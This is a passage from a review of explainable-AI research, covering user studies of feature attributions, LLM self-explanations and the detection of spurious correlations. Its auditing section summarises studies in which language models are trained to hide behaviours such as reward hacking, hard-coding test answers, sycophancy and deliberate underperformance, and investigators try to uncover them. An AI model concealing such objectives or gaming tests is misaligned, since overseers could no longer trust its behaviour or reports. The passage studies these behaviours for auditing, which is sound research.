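Chromik and colleagues conclude that the participants had an illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to believe we understand complicated things until someone asks us to explain them. But the explanations weren't the main cause, since online participants already rated their understanding at 4.33 before seeing any, and the explanations added only 0.42. The study can't show whether SHAP helped people predict, because nobody took the test without it.

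*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) included a comparison group without explanations. Shapley explanations improved people's scores on questions about understanding, but people who received them overrated their ability to generalise. A transparent explanation of how the whole algorithm worked was much better for generalising. Counterfactual explanations made people significantly worse at it, perhaps because they directed attention to the few features that a person could change.

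This is the most direct support here for Kästner and Crook's premise that narrow explanations don't add up to general insight, at least for ordinary readers. It doesn't show that a large neural network could have a transparent explanation that people would find as helpful.

### Saying what would change an output

Only the prototype method clearly succeeded in Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test. However, it is a network designed to classify inputs by comparing them with known examples, so its explanations aren't post-hoc. None of the methods that explained an existing network had a significant effect on this test.

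One example from the study shows how LIME can fail. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME's explanation listed five words, all with weights below 0.04, and a constant term of 0.91. A changed version of the sentence replaced three of those words, for instance "bittersweet" with "teary". Judging by the small weights, these changes shouldn't have mattered, but the prediction became negative. After seeing explanations of various kinds, the students predicted this result correctly in only 7 of 13 responses.

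The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions by the students. On film reviews, an increase from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. So researchers can't tell whether an explanation is useful just by asking people to rate it.

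Participants in the *Critical Empirical Study* thought that Shapley explanations helped them work out how to change a decision, but only counterfactual and transparent explanations significantly helped with that. Theorems on attribution give a reason to expect this, since a feature's score need not show which way the output will move when the feature changes.

Language models can now explain their answers in words. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether these explanations help people predict a model's other answers. They used 28 volunteers and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The volunteers saw a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

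Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is 14 more correct predictions out of 700 and could easily be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

The explanations were most useful when they contained a principle that also applied to the follow-up question. For example, one mentioned programmes that give free lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer used this to infer how GPT-4 would answer when asked whether all students are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations misled people. One compared the work of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, which led a volunteer to expect GPT-4 to call police work dangerous.

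The hardest follow-ups changed an assumption behind the original question, such as whether France had a king or a president. People predicted 36% of the answers correctly without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. This is a serious weakness, because the point of the task is to predict what happens when an important condition changes.

Hong and Roth also gave the task to AI judges, whose accuracy rose by about 15 to 31 points on average with explanations. The judges could decline to guess, so they may have improved partly by declining less often. An AI judge made the same prediction as people only about 60% of the time on the questions that people had also answered. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises the further problem that language models can bypass the explanations when making predictions. A large improvement by an AI judge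 is therefore weak evidence that an explanation would help a person.

### Making better decisions

Many user studies test whether people make better decisions about the world with a model's help, such as whether a review is fake, rather than whether people can predict the model. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports inconsistent results. In one study, people and an AI together did better than the AI alone, but explanations didn't help significantly more than showing the AI's confidence.

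Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, cite a large meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly improve AI-assisted decisions. They think researchers should first work out how much an explanation could possibly help. Their upper limit is:

Δ = E over x of [ max over a of E(u(a, s) | x) ] − max over a of E(u(a, s))

Here x is the information about a case, s is the truth, a is a possible decision, and u is the score for making that decision when s is true. The left-hand term is the average score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the information in each case. The right-hand term is the best average score for someone who makes the same decision every time. If Δ is small, explanations can't help much.

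Software computes an explanation from the input and the prediction, so the explanation contains no information that they don't. It therefore wouldn't help an ideal decision-maker, who knows exactly how that information relates to the truth. Explanations can only help people who find it hard to use the information they already have.

Guo and colleagues applied this approach to two older experiments. People judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive did badly without help, which left room for improvement. Highlighting words with LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. But highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, and the margins of error overlapped. So most of the benefit may have had nothing to do with LIME's explanation of the model.

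In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. With explanations, their accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points, even though one set of explanations came from experts. The explanations contained almost no useful information that people weren't already using. Guo and colleagues suggest testing people without explanations first, so that researchers can choose explanations that provide the information people miss.

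These results are discouraging for explanations as decision aids, but they are weaker evidence about whether explanations help people understand a model, since someone could understand perfectly how a model judges hotel reviews and still not know which reviews are fake.

### Finding a fault nobody has named

In LIME's husky experiment, explanations helped graduate students notice that a classifier relied on snow. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case where people don't know what to look for.

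They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, to assess X-rays of knees and to identify dog breeds. For the faulty versions, they added a spurious signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the signal to images it had put in other classes made it switch more than 85% of them to that class. For normal networks, the figure had to be below 10% for all three signals.

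The researchers then compared maps from four feature attribution methods, using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. These are the results for the tag, across all three tasks:

| Comparison | Gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, image with tag: does the map match the tag? | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 |
| Normal network, image with tag: does the map match the tag? | 0.41–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 |
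| Image without tag: do the two networks' maps match? | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 |

Someone who suspects the tag can therefore see it highlighted when a faulty network uses it. But they will also see it highlighted when a normal network doesn't use it, so the map is poor evidence of a fault. None of the methods worked reliably for the blurred background.

The last row represents someone who has no images with the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps wouldn't warn this person. But three of the methods scored only about 0.3 to 0.4, which the researchers call weak similarity, so their maps did differ between the faulty and normal networks. This difference probably wouldn't help in practice, because people don't usually have a normal network for comparison, and two maps can differ for many reasons.

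The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some knew about the possible spurious signals, while others had no warning. The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warned | Normal, no warning | Normal, warned |
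|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as stripes. It was the only method that led people to reject the faulty classifiers, and only when they had been told about the signals, so it helped them confirm a known fault.

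Even without a warning, the explanations seem to have made people slightly more suspicious of faulty classifiers, so "ineffective" is still a little too strong. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, the median rating was one point lower for faulty classifiers than for normal ones, whereas people without explanations rated both the same. But a rating of 3 is only neutral, and might not stop anyone from using the classifier.

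*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some post-hoc explanations may effectively reveal unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this problem. Such a score can show that explanations contain evidence of a fault, but a user study is needed to show that people notice it.

The study by Adebayo and colleagues didn't include methods that group explanations across a whole dataset, such as SpRAy, which exposed an aeroplane classifier's reliance on padding. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) point out that SpRAy needs a lot of human supervision and may miss artefacts that vary in shape and position. They instead find or generate the images that activate each neuron most strongly, measure how similarly the neurons respond to these images, and look for outliers among the neurons.

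They reason that watermarks and similar artefacts have little to do with the other things an image classifier detects. In popular image networks, the outliers often corresponded to unwanted concepts. This gives a person a short list of neurons to check without first guessing the fault. But a neuron that detects watermarks isn't necessarily a fault, since the network may hardly use it. A fault based on something ordinary, such as snow, also might not show up as an outlier. Bykov and colleagues noticed that one network's score for "Siberian husky" was high for snowy backgrounds, but they found this by looking at the photos with high scores.

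### Auditing language models

Language models can have faults that are much harder to see than a tag in a photo. One way to test methods for finding them is an auditing game, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden fault and challenge others to find it. In a game organised by Marks and colleagues in 2025, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective related to reward hacking (getting high scores in unintended ways). Four teams are too few to show which methods led to success, and the same people can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

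In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. For example, some versions favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The investigator could always chat with the model, and sometimes had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

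| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts from another AI | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a chat, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply that someone else has started, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Reports from a separate auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Their advantage came largely from the varied prompts, since the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat when the investigator had to write its own prompts.

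Tools that read or changed the models' internals helped the investigator with some models but not others. Half of the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from examples of it. Models in each half had also received either weaker or stronger training against confessing. With the weaker training, the five tools based on internals raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents, but made little difference on those that had learned from examples. With the stronger training, the tools made the investigator slightly worse on both kinds of model.

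Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped in one case. Some models were quietly sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator found this in only 1 of 16 attempts when it just chatted with them. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about those topics, and succeeded in 8 of 16. The features suggested a fault that the investigator hadn't thought of, which is what people hope explanations will do. But two of the tools that didn't use the models' internals succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts. Activation oracles, which are AI models trained to describe another model's activations in words, succeeded in 14.

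In other cases, the investigator had a good clue but didn't use it. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

Guo and colleagues found a similar gap in a simpler test. They trained one small language model with toxic comments and another without, then showed an AI judge the most important sparse autoencoder features for a given text to help it tell which model it was looking at. Three features contained nearly all the information the judge needed, but seeing them raised its accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Seeing five raised it by 4.

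AuditBench is good evidence that a limited AI investigator should usually start by asking a model more varied questions. A stronger investigator, or a human expert, might learn more from the model's internals. The investigator was told that each model had a hidden behavior, and it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, so the results don't show how often these tools would raise false alarms about a normal model. False alarms were a major problem with the attribution maps.

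Questioning a model isn't always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues describe another auditing game in which people with no access to internals couldn't identify models that deliberately underperformed. They also mention Minder and colleagues (2025), who gave an AI agent a comparison of a model's activations before and after extra training. The agent identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that only prompted the model. This is strong evidence that examining internals can help, but the method requires a copy of the earlier model, and the subject of the training is only a clue to what may have gone wrong.

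### Altering a model

To show that an explanation helps people alter a model, researchers have to compare the result with what people could achieve without the explanation. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, and developing new ones only when those fail.

In the newsgroup experiment, LIME's explanations helped non-experts choose misleading words to remove before retraining. This works when the fault is a feature that people can recognise and delete, but it's harder to see what they would delete to fix a language model that is too agreeable.

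Editing the parameters directly has been less successful than ordinary training, both in Bushnaq and colleagues' emoticon edit and in the language-model repairs of *WeightBench*. So far, direct editing looks most promising when good training examples are scarce.

Steering a model's activations can be quicker than either approach, but AuditBench shows that its effects can be hard to predict. Sheshadri and colleagues computed a direction for honesty by comparing activations on honest and dishonest answers, then added it to the models' activations. The models often confessed to misaligned behaviour they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads. Another direction, based on prompts that elicit confessions, was more useful and beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. People can therefore give a direction a sensible name without knowing what steering with it will do.

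One possible remedy is to look at what a feature connects to later in the network. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a preliminary report that these connections predict which features will steer a model's behaviour. If this holds up, researchers could choose better interventions before trying them. It would also mean that a label based only on what activates a feature leaves out information they need.

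*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field's practical record by listing several successes. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find an image classifier that was the best of its time. The discovery of induction heads, which help language models continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another type of model. Research on causal mechanisms has also improved methods for steering models.

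These are real benefits, but mostly for researchers designing new networks. They could train a new design based on an insight about how networks tend to work, and keep it if it performed better. Someone fixing an existing model needs to know which change will correct the fault and what else that change will affect.
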